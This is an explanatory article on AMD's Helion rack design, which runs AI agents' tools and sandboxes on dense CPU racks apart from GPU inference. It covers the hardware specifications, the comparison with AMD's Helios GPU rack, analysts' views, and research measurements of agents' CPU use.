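# AMD Helion and the debate over running AI agents on CPU racks apart from GPU inference

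## What is Helion, and what would it separate?

Helion is an open design for a data-center rack, the cabinet that holds servers with their power and network connections. Schroth reported in *AMD’s Helion Rack Packs 32,768 Zen 6 Cores* (2026) that the chipmaker AMD introduced it on October 12, 2026, in San Jose. The event was the Global Summit of the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry organization whose members share hardware designs. AMD intends the rack for AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model repeatedly decides on an action, has other software carry it out, and reads the result.

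One version of Helion has only CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software, and no GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. It would run the tools and code that agents call, while the models run on GPUs in other racks. Thomas (2026), in *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs*, quoted analysts who thought this separation could keep expensive GPUs busier, though the network it needs might reduce the savings. AMD published no customer results with the announcement, so claims about Helion's performance are plans or expectations, and the relevant measurements come from other hardware.

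### One step of a coding agent

For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to fix a program that misreads dates. (The example and its numbers are invented, but the order of events is typical.) The agent has two parts, which run on different chips. The model runs on a GPU in a server used for inference (running a trained model to produce output). A control program runs on a CPU. It keeps a transcript of the job and, at each step, sends the model that transcript and a list of the tools the model may use.

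The GPU processes this text and generates a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model can only generate text, so it cannot run the date tests itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a few lines of structured text that name a tool and its input, in this case a command to run the tests. The control program reads the tool call, checks that the developer has allowed such commands, and passes the command to a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do little harm.

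In the sandbox, a CPU loads the project, compiles any code that needs it and runs two hundred tests. Say this takes thirty seconds and three tests fail. During that time the GPU does no work for this agent, though it can serve other users' requests. The control program then adds the error messages to the transcript and sends it back to the model. If the inference server has kept its KV cache, the stored intermediate results of the conversation so far, the GPU only has to process the new lines. The model generates another tool call, perhaps an edit to the line that swaps day and month, and the loop repeats.

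Everything in this story except the model's own computation is agent execution. Under the CPU-only design, the control program, sandbox, compiler and tests would all move to the Helion rack. The model and its KV cache would stay with the GPUs, as would the host CPU, which sits in the same server, queues incoming requests and sends the GPUs their work. According to Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale*, GPUs still do most AI computation, but complex inference systems need a good deal of CPU capacity around them. A separate CPU rack can take over running the agents' tools, but the GPU servers would still need their own CPUs.

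Many agents already run apart from their models. When a company runs an agent on its own servers and calls a commercial model over the internet, the sandbox and the GPU sit in different buildings and exchange text. AMD is offering a rack specialized for the sandbox side of this existing separation. Any savings depend on where the sandboxes would otherwise run. An operator who now runs them on the host CPUs of GPU servers could move them to the new rack, while one who already rents ordinary CPU servers for them would only be switching to a denser kind of CPU server.

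### Two racks under one name

*AMD Helion brings agentic AI compute at rack scale* (Gibson, 2026) reads as AMD's own announcement. In it, AMD describes two example configurations and leaves its partners free to build others.

The CPU-only rack is for hyperscale customers, the largest cloud and internet companies. AMD describes its purpose as "dedicated capacity for agent execution and connections to separate model inference infrastructure". It would hold up to 32,768 cores, the parts of a processor that execute programs. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helion reference design for agentic AI servers*, that total relies on the EPYC 9996, a 256-core chip from AMD's sixth generation of server CPUs, code-named Venice. A full rack would contain 128 of these chips.

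AMD designed both the processor and the rack with agents in mind. Constellation Research's *AMD makes case for integrated Helios AI stack with new GPUs, CPUs* describes the line with up to 256 cores as designed for agent sandboxes, with up to 512 threads per chip (a thread is one stream of instructions, and each core can handle two). If every sandbox had two cores to itself, a full rack could run 16,384 sandboxes at once, provided it had enough memory.

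The all-in-one rack is for enterprises that want everything in one cabinet. It combines servers with EPYC CPUs, servers with up to 16 of AMD's Instinct MI350P GPUs, and general-purpose machines. The coding agent's tests would still run on a different machine from the model, but the tool call would travel only a meter or two within the cabinet. The debate over separate racks concerns the CPU-only version. The two headline numbers, 32,768 cores and 16 GPUs, are maxima for different racks, and no announced configuration offers both.

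Helion also includes what AMD calls a token router. *最高支持3.2万个CPU核心！AMD推出Helion智能体AI机架* (李, 2026) gives the clearest account of it: the router distributes agents' model calls among frontier models (the most capable ones, usually hosted by their developers) and open-source models, on different inference systems. Thomas adds that an enterprise could use a cloud-hosted frontier model alongside open-source models running inside the rack. The date-fixing agent might send the hard question of why the tests fail to the frontier model, and have a cheaper model condense a long error log. The router selects which model answers but doesn't affect where the sandbox runs. Neither 李 nor Thomas explains what rule it would use to choose a model.

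AMD also lists network bandwidth of up to 102 terabits per second but doesn't say how it calculates the figure. ServerNews' *AMD «загнала» ИИ-агентов в стойку Helion* (2026) gives the figure as 102.4 and applies it to the all-in-one rack.

Both versions can come with air or liquid cooling. Cooling affects who could install one, and AMD promises that customers can deploy Helion in their existing IT infrastructure. Udinmwen (2026) doubted this in *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack*, noting that AMD's presentation left out power and cooling and that the rack could be too much for traditional data centers. A month later, EconoTimes' *AMD's Helion Range Has More Than 10 Certified Rack Models* (2026) gave figures of about 120 kilowatts for a liquid-cooled CPU rack and about 60 for an air-cooled one. It named no source, so these figures are provisional.

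If they are right, the air-cooled rack probably holds far fewer processors. Spread over 128 processors, 120 kilowatts comes to roughly 940 watts each, including a share of the memory, networking and fans. At the same rate, 60 kilowatts would supply 64 processors, or 16,384 cores. An operator could fit more by choosing chips that are slower or use less power, but the air-cooled version may well not reach 32,768 cores. Even 60 kilowatts is several times what many older server rooms can deliver to one rack.

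### Helion beside Helios

AMD's Helion is easy to confuse with Helios, the company's GPU rack. Helios contains 72 Instinct MI455X GPUs and 18 EPYC CPUs, and AMD presents it as a machine for frontier AI, both for training large models and for running them at scale. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* describes 18 trays, each with four GPUs and one 96-core CPU. AMD writes that the CPUs have "up to 256 cores", so other versions may exist. Each GPU has 24 host cores with the 96-core chip and would have 64 with a 256-core chip.

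| | Helion, CPU-only | Helion, all-in-one | Helios |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | up to 128 (32,768 cores) | EPYC servers beside the GPU servers | 18 |
| GPUs | none | up to 16 MI350P | 72 MI455X |
| Width | about 60 cm | about 60 cm | about 120 cm |
| Cooling | air or liquid | air or liquid | liquid |
| Intended work | agent execution, with inference elsewhere | agent execution and inference together | training and large-scale inference |
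| Status | planned for November 2026 | planned for November 2026 | in production by July 2026 |

A full CPU-only Helion would hold about 19 times as many CPU cores as a Helios rack with 96-core chips, in half the width. *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores* (Killian, 2026) reports that customers can deploy Helion alone or with Helios. One rack of each would give every GPU 455 cores for agent work, in addition to its 24 host cores. Testing would have to show whether agents could use that many, and AMD's announcement gave no recommended ratio of Helion to Helios racks.

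Killian says Helion is smaller because agentic workloads are much less GPU-heavy than tasks such as image generation. That fairly describes the work inside the CPU-only rack, but it is less convincing for agents as a whole. The coding agent needs the model again after every test run, and those calls run on GPUs elsewhere, so a customer who buys CPU-only racks still has to own or rent GPU capacity for inference.

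Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, put the price of a Helios rack at $5 million to $5.5 million, or $69,000 to $76,000 per GPU, including its share of everything else in the rack. These high prices are why the debate centers on accelerator utilization, the share of the capacity of a GPU or other specialized AI chip that does useful work over a period.

AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* describes Helios as a reference design, which partners build and sell under their own brands. Helion follows the same model. Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo published statements of support, and *AMD, AI 에이전트용 서버 랙 공개…CPU·GPU 필요에 따라 조합* (박, 2026) adds Supermicro and Hon Hai to the companies that plan to back it. AMD also plans to contribute the Helion specification to OCP so that other companies can develop and adopt it. The specification and the software the rack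 supports would be open, but the configurations AMD has described all use its own processors.

### A different way of dividing the work

AMD is involved in a second kind of separation, which runs the two stages of inference on different hardware. Reports on "disaggregated" AI hardware can confuse the two kinds. The first stage, prefill, processes the whole prompt and builds the KV cache. The second, decode, reads that cache and generates the answer one token at a time. Prefill benefits from a great deal of parallel arithmetic, while decode depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, so each stage may benefit from its own hardware.

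On July 23, 2026, AMD and Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, announced a plan to split inference this way, with Helios handling prefill and the Cerebras chip handling decode. The service is due on Cerebras's cloud in the second half of the year. eWEEK's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips* (2026) reports that the companies project up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as a Cerebras-only system. The projection comes from their own modeling, and they had not disclosed prices or end-to-end production results. Even if the projection is accurate, it isn't evidence for Helion, because it covers only inference, which Helion's CPU-only rack leaves to other machines.

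In the date-fixing example, the Cerebras plan would split the inference that produces the tool call, while Helion would split the work later, between the finished tool call and the test run. Splitting inference requires moving the KV cache, which can run to gigabytes for a long prompt, from one chip to another in the middle of a reply. Running agents on separate racks only requires moving commands and their output between replies, often a few kilobytes of text. An operator could do either or both. With both, a Helios rack would process the prompt, a Cerebras system would generate the tool call and a Helion rack would run the tests.

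### Availability and open details

In the announcement that Gibson carried, AMD wrote that Helion configurations were under development with partners and "planned to be available in November 2026". Tom's Hardware's launch-day headline said the design "ships next year". Both could be right if partners take orders in November and deliver in 2027, but neither source says so. The November date comes from AMD itself.

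On November 12, EconoTimes reported more than 10 certified rack models but did not name the certifying body, the manufacturers or a price. Certification means that a partner may sell a model. Mid-November coverage therefore suggests that the program was moving roughly on AMD's schedule, but it doesn't establish that any customer had received a rack.

Sources also disagree about which version of OCP's Open Rack standard Helion follows. ServerNews, which worked from AMD's press release, and Killian both say version 3, while Tom's Hardware says version 4. The announcement text in Gibson's article mentions only an OCP specification. The evidence for version 3 is stronger, but a buyer would need to confirm the version before ordering. The difference doesn't affect the argument about separating agents from GPUs, since Killian and Tom's Hardware both describe a standard 21-inch rack.

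## What did AMD and the analysts say about the separation?

AMD began arguing for separate CPU racks five months before it announced Helion. Dan McNamara, who runs its server and enterprise AI business, wrote two posts about them for AMD's website in May and June 2026. In Network World on October 13, the day after the launch, Thomas reported the views of analysts Lian Jye Su of Omdia, Kanishka Chauhan of Gartner and Charlie Dai of Forrester. Their firms advise companies that buy and sell technology.

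### AMD's case

In AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026), McNamara compares agents with chatbots. A chatbot answers a user's question and the exchange ends. In servers built for chatbots, one CPU scheduled the work, moved data and managed the machine for four to eight GPUs. An agent gives CPUs more to do because it breaks a goal into steps, queries databases, calls outside services, checks permissions, validates its output and repeats the process. McNamara lists three jobs for CPUs: orchestration (managing the sequence of steps), running the tool calls, and applying security rules to each action.

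Andani, explaining AMD's view to SiliconANGLE (2026), said these jobs suit CPUs because they are serial, meaning each operation has to wait for the one before. GPUs are fast because they do the same operation on thousands of numbers at once, which doesn't help a program that must open a file before it can read it. Andani described only the planning step as shared work, since the agent needs the model to plan. Many agents can run at the same time, so a data center running serial jobs still needs many cores.

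That explains which chip should do the work, but not how much work there is. A tool call that fetches an exchange rate from a remote service might use a core for a few milliseconds, while one that compiles a large program can use dozens of cores for minutes. McNamara's posts include no measurements of agents.

McNamara warns that GPUs wait when the CPU side is too small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company runs 1,000 coding agents, each of which alternates between 10 seconds of model time and 30 seconds of tests on two cores. With enough cores, about 750 agents are running tests at any moment, on 1,500 cores, and the GPUs receive 25 requests a second. If the company has only 750 cores, 375 tests can run at once, and the GPUs receive only 12.5 requests a second. Starting more agents just lengthens the queue for cores. Requests from other users, if there are any, could fill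 the gap.

More CPUs anywhere within reach would fix this shortage, but McNamara tells planners that adding them to their GPU servers is the wrong answer and that agents call for "entirely new racks of CPU servers". The May post gives little reason for this. McNamara offers a better one in AMD's *Agentic AI Isn’t One Workload. It’s an End-to-End Workflow* (2026), saying that hosting GPUs and running sandboxes favor different chips. A host CPU needs fast cores and plenty of memory bandwidth to keep its GPUs supplied with instructions, and it may need fewer cores than buyers expect. AMD suggests a 64-core chip that runs at up to 5 gigahertz. For sandboxes, the number of cores can matter more than their speed, so AMD suggests chips with 192 cores and, in the Venice generation, 256.

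AMD also separates these workloads in its business planning. According to Futurum Group's *AMD Advancing AI 2026*, the company estimates separate market sizes for host CPUs, agent sandboxes and general-purpose servers, and measures the sandbox chips in agents per watt. That unit is hard to interpret without knowing what each agent does, since an agent that compiles code uses far more power than one that looks up prices.

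Agent execution and inference can share a rack even if they use different chips, as they would in the all-in-one Helion. Separate racks make more sense if customers also need different ratios of CPUs to GPUs. A customer whose agents compile code all day needs many more CPU cores per GPU than one whose agents summarize documents. In the launch text that Gibson carried, AMD promises that partners can match agent execution and inference to each customer's performance, power and cost requirements.

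AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said at the launch event that she expects data centers to mix CPUs, GPUs and custom chips, and that no one company has all the best parts. A CPU rack that connects to inference systems elsewhere fits that view. It would also give AMD something to sell to customers who bought their accelerators from a competitor.

McNamara treats the network as essential to all this. "If networking is an afterthought, agents stall," McNamara wrote in AMD's May post, adding that a messy data path increases delay and that orchestration software must handle many agents at once. In *AI Infrastructure, A System-Level Challenge*, which promotes the Helios GPU rack, AMD similarly warns that without a clear plan, each expansion risks "new networking, integration and operational challenges". AMD presents Helios as the remedy because its parts arrive as one system. But a customer who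 puts a CPU-only Helion next to it has another rack to connect and manage. AMD had therefore already raised, in general terms, the analysts' later concern about the network. McNamara doesn't specify in the posts how fast the link between the racks must be or what it would cost.

AMD has an obvious interest in the answer. In May, McNamara expected the server CPU market to exceed $120 billion a year by 2030. By July, the company's forecast was over $200 billion, up from about $60 billion a year earlier, according to Futurum Group. Frontier Enterprise's *ai agents are changing where enterprise computing happens* reports that Lisa Su puts the current market at around $25 billion. So AMD is predicting eightfold growth in four or five years, or roughly 50 to 70 percent a year.

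Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, made the same case at the RAISE conference in July, saying that agents rely more heavily on CPUs. *AMD's CTO on why agentic AI needs more CPUs* (Constantin, 2026) linked his claim to AMD's rise toward a trillion-dollar valuation. *AMD expands server CPU ambitions as Helios moves its AI business* (Hsiao, 2026) reported on November 4 that AMD, on a later earnings call, highlighted demand both for CPUs that run agents and for CPUs that support accelerators. AMD benefits from both, but only demand for CPUs that run agents is evidence for a CPU-only rack.

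### Lian Jye Su's ratio

Lian Jye Su, Omdia's chief analyst, agrees with AMD about the direction. Su told Thomas that the AI industry already expects the ratio of XPUs (GPUs and custom AI chips) to CPUs to change, "going from 16:1 to 4:1 and eventually 1:1". The quoted forecast has no dates. It also reflects what the industry expects, and AMD is a large part of that industry, so it is weaker evidence than independent confirmation.

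The forecasts converge on one accelerator per CPU but start from different ratios. Su starts at 16 accelerators per CPU, Andani at 8, and McNamara at 4 to 8. McNamara and Andani add that CPUs may come to outnumber GPUs. Su's starting ratio may be higher because her count includes custom chips, or because she is describing different machines.

Killian describes Helios as having four GPUs for each CPU, so it has already reached Su's second stage without a separate rack for agents. Su treats this ratio as a step toward the agent era, but McNamara gives it as typical for chatbots, the stage before agents.

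A ratio of chips also doesn't account for how many cores each CPU has. The table below shows CPU cores per GPU for several arrangements. It uses the 32-core chips that AMD says many enterprises still buy as standard, the 64-core host chip that AMD suggests, and Helios with either ServeTheHome's figure of 96 cores per host CPU or Mujtaba's figure of 256.

| Arrangement | GPUs per CPU | CPU cores per GPU |
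|---|---|---|
| One 64-core CPU for eight GPUs | 8 | 8 |
| Helios with 96-core CPUs | 4 | 24 |
| Helios with 256-core CPUs | 4 | 64 |
| One 32-core CPU for each GPU | 1 | 32 |
| One 64-core CPU for each GPU | 1 | 64 |
| Helios with 96-core CPUs, plus 54 CPUs in a Helion rack | 1 | 216 |
| Helios with 96-core CPUs, plus a full Helion rack | about 0.5 | 479 |

A 1:1 ratio of GPUs to CPUs could mean 32 cores per GPU or 216. A customer who moved from 256-core Helios hosts to one 64-core CPU per GPU would go from 4:1 to 1:1 without gaining any cores. Converge Digest lists Venice designs with 96, 128 and 256 cores, so a customer could also get well over twice as many cores by choosing a bigger chip, without changing the ratio. Core counts are an imperfect measure too, because the cores that AMD recommends for host CPUs are faster than the ones it packs densely for sandboxes.

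The last two rows depend on CPUs outside the GPU rack, so counting only the chips inside GPU servers would miss them. A Helios rack has 18 CPUs for 72 GPUs and needs 54 more CPUs to reach 1:1. A full Helion holds 128, enough to bring about 2.4 Helios racks to that ratio. If a customer bought one of each, the CPUs would outnumber the GPUs about two to one, though every GPU server would still have four GPUs per CPU. McNamara also expects agents to put much more load on the databases and business software that companies already run, and it is unclear whether the CPUs in those servers should count as agent hardware.

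A forecast of GPUs per CPU also depends on how fast GPUs will get. AMD's *AAI 2026* claims that the MI455X generates tokens 34 times as fast as the earlier MI355X. Real agents may see a much smaller speedup, but if they saw even a tenth of AMD's figure, each GPU would produce tool calls 3.4 times as fast and need 3.4 times as many CPU cores, even though the agents hadn't changed.

For a buyer, spending is probably a more useful measure than the number of chips or cores. Lisa Su expects the accelerator market to reach about $1.4 trillion by 2030, seven times AMD's forecast for server CPUs. Even under AMD's optimistic view of CPU demand, customers would spend most of their money on accelerators. If that holds, keeping accelerators busy affects the total bill more than saving on CPUs does.

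Su's ratio also doesn't specify where the CPUs are. The forecast would come true whether every customer bought CPU-only racks or put one CPU next to each GPU in the same server. It therefore supports AMD's claim that agents need more CPUs, but not its claim that those CPUs belong in separate racks. In AMD's June post, McNamara comes close to setting the ratio aside by advising technology chiefs to choose hardware based on what each stage of an agent's work requires, instead of asking how many CPUs or GPUs they need.

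### How new is the arrangement?

Kanishka Chauhan, a senior principal analyst at Gartner, was more restrained. According to Thomas, Chauhan thinks Helion reflects a division of work that already exists in enterprise AI and does not fundamentally change how companies design AI applications. CPUs already do much of the orchestration around models that run on GPUs.

McNamara, by contrast, calls the move to agents a structural shift in data center architecture. The two claims are compatible, because Chauhan is talking about how applications are designed and McNamara about the machines that operators buy to run them. An application's design can stay the same while the number of CPUs behind it grows tenfold. McNamara's June account of a typical agent supports Chauhan's claim, since much of the agent's work is querying databases and calling business applications that companies have run on CPUs for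 decades. Data Center Frontier similarly concluded in its coverage of Helios that AI at large scale creates more conventional computing instead of replacing it.

If Chauhan is right, Helion should be fairly easy to adopt. A control program that already sends its tool calls to a sandbox over a network can send them to one in a Helion rack instead, with little code to rewrite. But a company that already runs its agents apart from its GPUs would gain less from Helion, because it already has whatever benefit separation itself brings.

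Chauhan's view doesn't conflict with Su's forecast either. Su expects CPUs to do a growing share of the work, and Chauhan says they already did some of it before Helion. Neither told Thomas that GPUs should take over the tools or that agents would need fewer CPUs. The analysts agree more about where the hardware is heading than about how big a change it is.

### What might it cost?

Charlie Dai, a principal analyst at Forrester, directly addressed what the separation would allow data center operators to do. According to the summary at the top of Thomas's article, "analysts" expect the separation to improve accelerator utilization, but say the network demands "may complicate deployment and erode potential cost savings". The summary attributes these views to analysts as a group, so none of them should be read as one person's position.

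Complicated deployment and eroded savings are separate problems. Deployment takes time and skilled labor, mostly at the start. A large customer can spread that work over hundreds of identical racks, so each rack takes less of it than it would for a company that buys two. The savings erode because the network equipment has to be bought for every rack. The summary is cautiously worded on both points and includes no amounts, so the savings could shrink considerably and still be worthwhile.

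Forrester's *AMD’s AI Strategy Is Shifting From Chips To Systems*, an unsigned piece about AMD's July event, argues that agents require companies to optimize computing, networking, storage, memory and software together, and that buyers can no longer judge AI systems one component at a time. The piece predates Helion and doesn't discuss CPU-only racks. By that reasoning, though, a customer learns little from the price of a Helion rack without adding the cost of the switches, the cabling and the staff to run them.

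Data Center Frontier asked whether operators will increasingly get CPUs and GPUs as tightly paired parts of one platform or keep buying them separately. AMD now sells both options. Helios comes with its CPUs and GPUs already matched, and AMD has taken on much of the work of connecting them. With a CPU-only Helion, the customer can choose how many CPUs to buy for each GPU, but the customer or a partner must connect them.

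AMD and the analysts agree that the network matters. McNamara presents it as something a competent operator will get right, while the analysts in Thomas's summary count it as a cost to weigh against the gain in utilization. Both can be correct, because an operator who follows McNamara's advice and buys a fast network spends some of the savings on it.

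## How much of an agent's running time goes to CPU work?

AMD's case for CPU racks depends on agents giving CPUs a great deal of work, but McNamara's posts include no measurements of how much. Researchers have been measuring this since late 2025, on hardware other than Helion, and have found that work outside the model takes between 2 and 90 percent of an agent's running time.

Agents do differ that much, but the studies also count different things. Suppose an agent queries a web search service and waits 1.3 seconds for the results. Its own CPU works for perhaps a few milliseconds, to send the query and read the reply, because the search company's machines do the searching. If the operator has reserved two cores for this agent's sandbox, nobody else can use them during the wait, so the search ties up 2.6 core-seconds.

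Waiting time affects how soon the user gets an answer. CPU time sets the minimum number of cores the work needs. Reserved capacity determines how many cores the operator has to buy, unless agents share them. A finding that tools take 60 percent of an agent's time is a measure of waiting time only.

### How long agents wait for their tools

Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, found that tools running on CPUs took up to 89 percent of the time from a request to its final answer. Some of the team, including Kundu, work at Intel, which sells server CPUs. The team ran five agents on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and the other had Nvidia's 72-core Grace CPU and a faster GPU, the H200. The agents' models had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

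| Agent | Main tool | Tool's share of latency, RTX Pro 6000 | Tool's share of latency, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from documents (Haystack) | exact search of 115 GB of text | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Chemistry (ChemCrow), large molecules | computing molecules' 3D shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Web research (LangChain) | summarizing web pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Coding (SWE-Agent) | running shell commands and Python | 25–38% | up to 65% |
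| Mathematics (Toolformer) | online calculator | about 12% | about 23% |

The highest figures come from two demanding tools. One is exact search, which compares the question with every entry in the collection. Many production systems use approximate search, which checks only part of the collection and needs far less computing. The chemistry agent's figure depends on the molecule. With medium-sized molecules, the model took more than half the time on both machines.

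Chang, Zhou and colleagues tested a wider range of agents in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026). They built AgentSysBench, a set of ten agent applications fitted with the same measuring tools, and ran 4,641 requests that led to about 65,000 model calls and 118,000 tool calls. For most applications, they ran every part except the language model in separate containers on one GPU server, and used the model through Alibaba's commercial service. In five of the ten applications, work outside the language model took the largest share of the time or roughly tied with the model. The table covers six applications for which they describe the split.

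| Application | Main work outside the language model | Share of running time | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi-AutoR, machine-learning research | running experiments | 90% | GPU |
| GUIAgent, operating a desktop | desktop sandbox | over 70% | CPU |
| WebAgent, using websites | browser | up to about 53% | CPU and network |
| RAG, answering from documents | vector database | 47% | memory |
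| DeepResearch, writing reports | embedding (turning text into numbers for searching) | 43–47% | usually GPU |
| Claude Code, general assistant | search, files and shell commands | about 10% to 84% | depends on the tool |

Work outside the language model is therefore not all CPU work. Pi-AutoR has the highest share in the table, but its experiments run in containers with GPUs, so a CPU-only rack could not run them. Embedding also uses a neural network, though a much smaller one than the language model.

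At the other extreme, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, found that tools took little of the running time. They tested whether models solve more problems when they have a computer to use. Their system, LLM-in-Sandbox, gave each model a plain Linux sandbox and tasks in mathematics, the sciences, long documents and following instructions. They timed it on one Nvidia DGX server with 64 queries running at once. Running commands in the sandbox took 2.3 percent of total time for DeepSeek-V3.2, 2.2 percent for MiniMax-M2, 1.9 percent for Kimi-K2 and 3.5 percent for Qwen3-Coder. The commands finished quickly, although their output made up 37 to 51 percent of all the tokens in the transcripts.

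### Why the shares differ so much

Much of the difference comes from the tools the agents use. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) timed the commands that coding agents run. The median call to grep, which searches files for text, took 2.9 milliseconds. The median call to pip, which installs Python packages, took 4.2 seconds, about 1,450 times as long. Agents usually make both calls through the same shell tool, so the number of tool calls is a poor guide to the time they take. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) makes the same point about shell commands that inspect files and those that run tests. Cheng's agents mostly searched files and ran short scripts, while Raj's document agent worked through 115 gigabytes of text.

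*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. Only 4 percent of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but those calls took 85 percent of all tool time. A benchmark made of short, tidy tasks could easily miss these long calls. The recordings show how long the calls lasted but not how much CPU work they involved. A ten-minute call might be compiling a program on the local CPU or waiting for a job on another machine.

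The share of running time spent on tools also depends on how fast the model runs. Suppose an agent spends 60 seconds on the model and 40 seconds on tools, so tools take 40 percent of the time. If a new GPU makes the model three times as fast, the model takes 20 seconds and the tools' share rises to 67 percent. The CPU still does the same work for this task, although a faster GPU can keep more cores busy.

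In Raj's coding agent, tools took at most 38 percent of the running time with the RTX Pro 6000 and up to 65 percent with the H200. Chang and colleagues produced the opposite effect by using slower language models to write and summarize DeepResearch's reports. When they replaced a version of DeepSeek that generates 51 tokens per second with one that generates 21, the language models' share of the time rose from 38 to 49 percent, overtaking embedding's share.

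The model also runs more slowly on a busy server. When Chang's team raised the number of GUIAgent requests that the GPU processed together from one to four, the time per token rose from 7 to 30 milliseconds, and the model replaced the desktop as the slowest part. Many benchmarks run one request at a time, which probably overstates the tools' share of running time compared with a busy service, unless that service is also short of CPUs. Cheng's tests had 64 queries sharing one server, which helps explain why the sandbox's share was so small.

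Where each part of an agent runs also matters. Raj's document agent searched a collection on the same machine, so that machine's CPU did the searching. Chang's team also studied a commercial question-answering agent that sends its searches to the web. Those searches took 1.35 seconds each on average and made up 35 percent of the median session's latency. An operator who saw only that percentage might buy more CPUs, which would barely speed up the searches. Moving parts onto separate machines can also add network time, as Chang's team found when they spread a document-search application across several servers.

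### How much CPU time tool calls use

How many cores agents need depends on what the CPU does during a call. Hong measured this for ten agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent's loop, on 11 coding tasks. The agents ran on a large Intel server and called a DeepSeek model over the internet. They spent 47 to 78 percent of their time waiting for the model and about 22 to 43 percent running tools.

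Hong divided each tool call's CPU time by its duration, so a result of 1 means the call kept one core busy throughout. The medians ranged from 0.68 for the framework CrewAI to 1.41 for CAMEL, and most were close to 1 or above it. A coding agent therefore usually occupies at least one full core while it runs a tool, and its CPU use falls almost to zero while it waits for the model.

Multiplying the two ranges suggests that a running coding agent uses between 0.15 and 0.6 of a core on average. The estimate is rough because a median gives a three-millisecond file search the same weight as a long test run, although long calls affect the average most.

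The agent framework also affects the amount of CPU work. On the same tasks, MetaGPT started a median of 117 programs per tool call, compared with three for CAMEL. Some CPU work is also wasted. The median SWE-agent run included more than 180 errors, and a failed package installation used nearly as much CPU time as a successful one. Better agent software might therefore reduce demand for CPUs.

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 144 programming tasks with two models and found even lower CPU use. The agents used on average only 13 percent of one core with one model and 8 percent with the other, even though tool calls and start-up together took 55 to 60 percent of the time. Starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48 percent of the total time, and tool calls only 13 to 24 percent.

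In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) measured both waiting and CPU use on a rented server with an AMD EPYC processor, an older chip from the same family as Helion's. They recorded a Gemini model's replies and replayed them so every test had the same tool calls. For the last column of the table, they sent a request every two seconds and raised the number of cores the tools shared from two to eight.

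| Task | Time spent in local tools | Average CPU use per request | Speed-up from 2 to 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from documents | 62% | 0.86 of a core | 13 times |
| Coding | 39% | 0.22 of a core | 1.9 times |
| Web search | 10.5% | 0.14 of a core | 1.04 times |

The web search agent spent 49 percent of its time waiting for outside web services, so extra cores made almost no difference. The coding agent gained less from extra cores when the model was slower. When replies took three times as long, going from two cores to eight made the agent only 1.09 times as fast, because fewer agents were running tools at once. In one set of coding tasks, the disk was the main bottleneck, because programs were already writing data about as fast as the disk could accept it and CPU cores waited for the writes to finish.

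Energy use also indicates how hard the CPU works. Raj and colleagues measured how much energy each chip in the H200 machine used above its idle level. The CPU accounted for 61 percent of the total when running the document agent. For the coding agent, the CPU's share was 10 to 16 percent with up to eight simultaneous requests and 33 percent with 128.

### What sandboxes hold while they wait

An agent that isn't using the CPU may still take up memory. In Chang's tests, the median sandbox needed about 0.8 GB at its peak, but one session reached 28 GB while compiling a program and running its tests. If each of the 16,384 two-core sandboxes in a full Helion rack needed 0.8 GB, the rack would need about 13 terabytes, or roughly 100 GB for each of its 128 processors, which is ordinary for a server. If every sandbox needed 28 GB at the same time, the total would be 459 terabytes, or 3.6 terabytes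 per processor. The sandboxes wouldn't all compile at once, so the operator has to estimate a requirement between these two totals.

Memory can run out well before the CPU does. Zheng's agents each used 2 to 4 GB at their peak, so a computer with 128 GB could safely hold only 32 to 64 of them. Zheng and colleagues calculated that this many agents would use less than 36 percent of their test machine's 24 cores. The remaining cores would be stranded capacity, meaning they would sit idle because the memory was full. Cheng's sandboxes, which did lighter work, used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at their peak, so 512 of them would fit in 100 GB.

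People also leave agents waiting. Chang's team examined one day of records from three commercial services, including 35,037 sessions with a coding agent. In the median session, the model or a tool was active for only 20 percent of the time. The rest was spent on waits, such as waiting for a person to approve an action or give the next instruction. Most of these waits lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. Each session's sandbox stayed allocated throughout because it held files and programs that the agent would need when the person came back.

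Reserving cores for each agent can therefore leave most of a CPU rack idle. Suppose an operator fills a Helion rack with 16,384 coding agents and reserves two cores for each. At Choi's average of 0.22 of a core per agent, they would use about 3,600 of the 32,768 cores, or 11 percent. If the sandboxes also stayed open between instructions and were active only a fifth of the time, average use would fall to about 2 percent. Chang's team tested software that moves idle sandboxes out of memory, which would let an operator fit in more agents. An operator can also let agents share cores, since thousands of agents are unlikely to all run their tests at once.

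### Which workloads would need a dense CPU rack?

If agents share cores, a Helion rack can run a very large number of them before it is full. At Choi's averages, 32,768 cores could handle about 38,000 simultaneous document searches, 149,000 coding tasks or 234,000 web research tasks. An operator would leave some cores free for busy periods, and Helion's newer cores may be faster than the ones Choi's team used. Still, only the largest agent providers are likely to reach such numbers, and AMD is aiming the CPU-only version at them.

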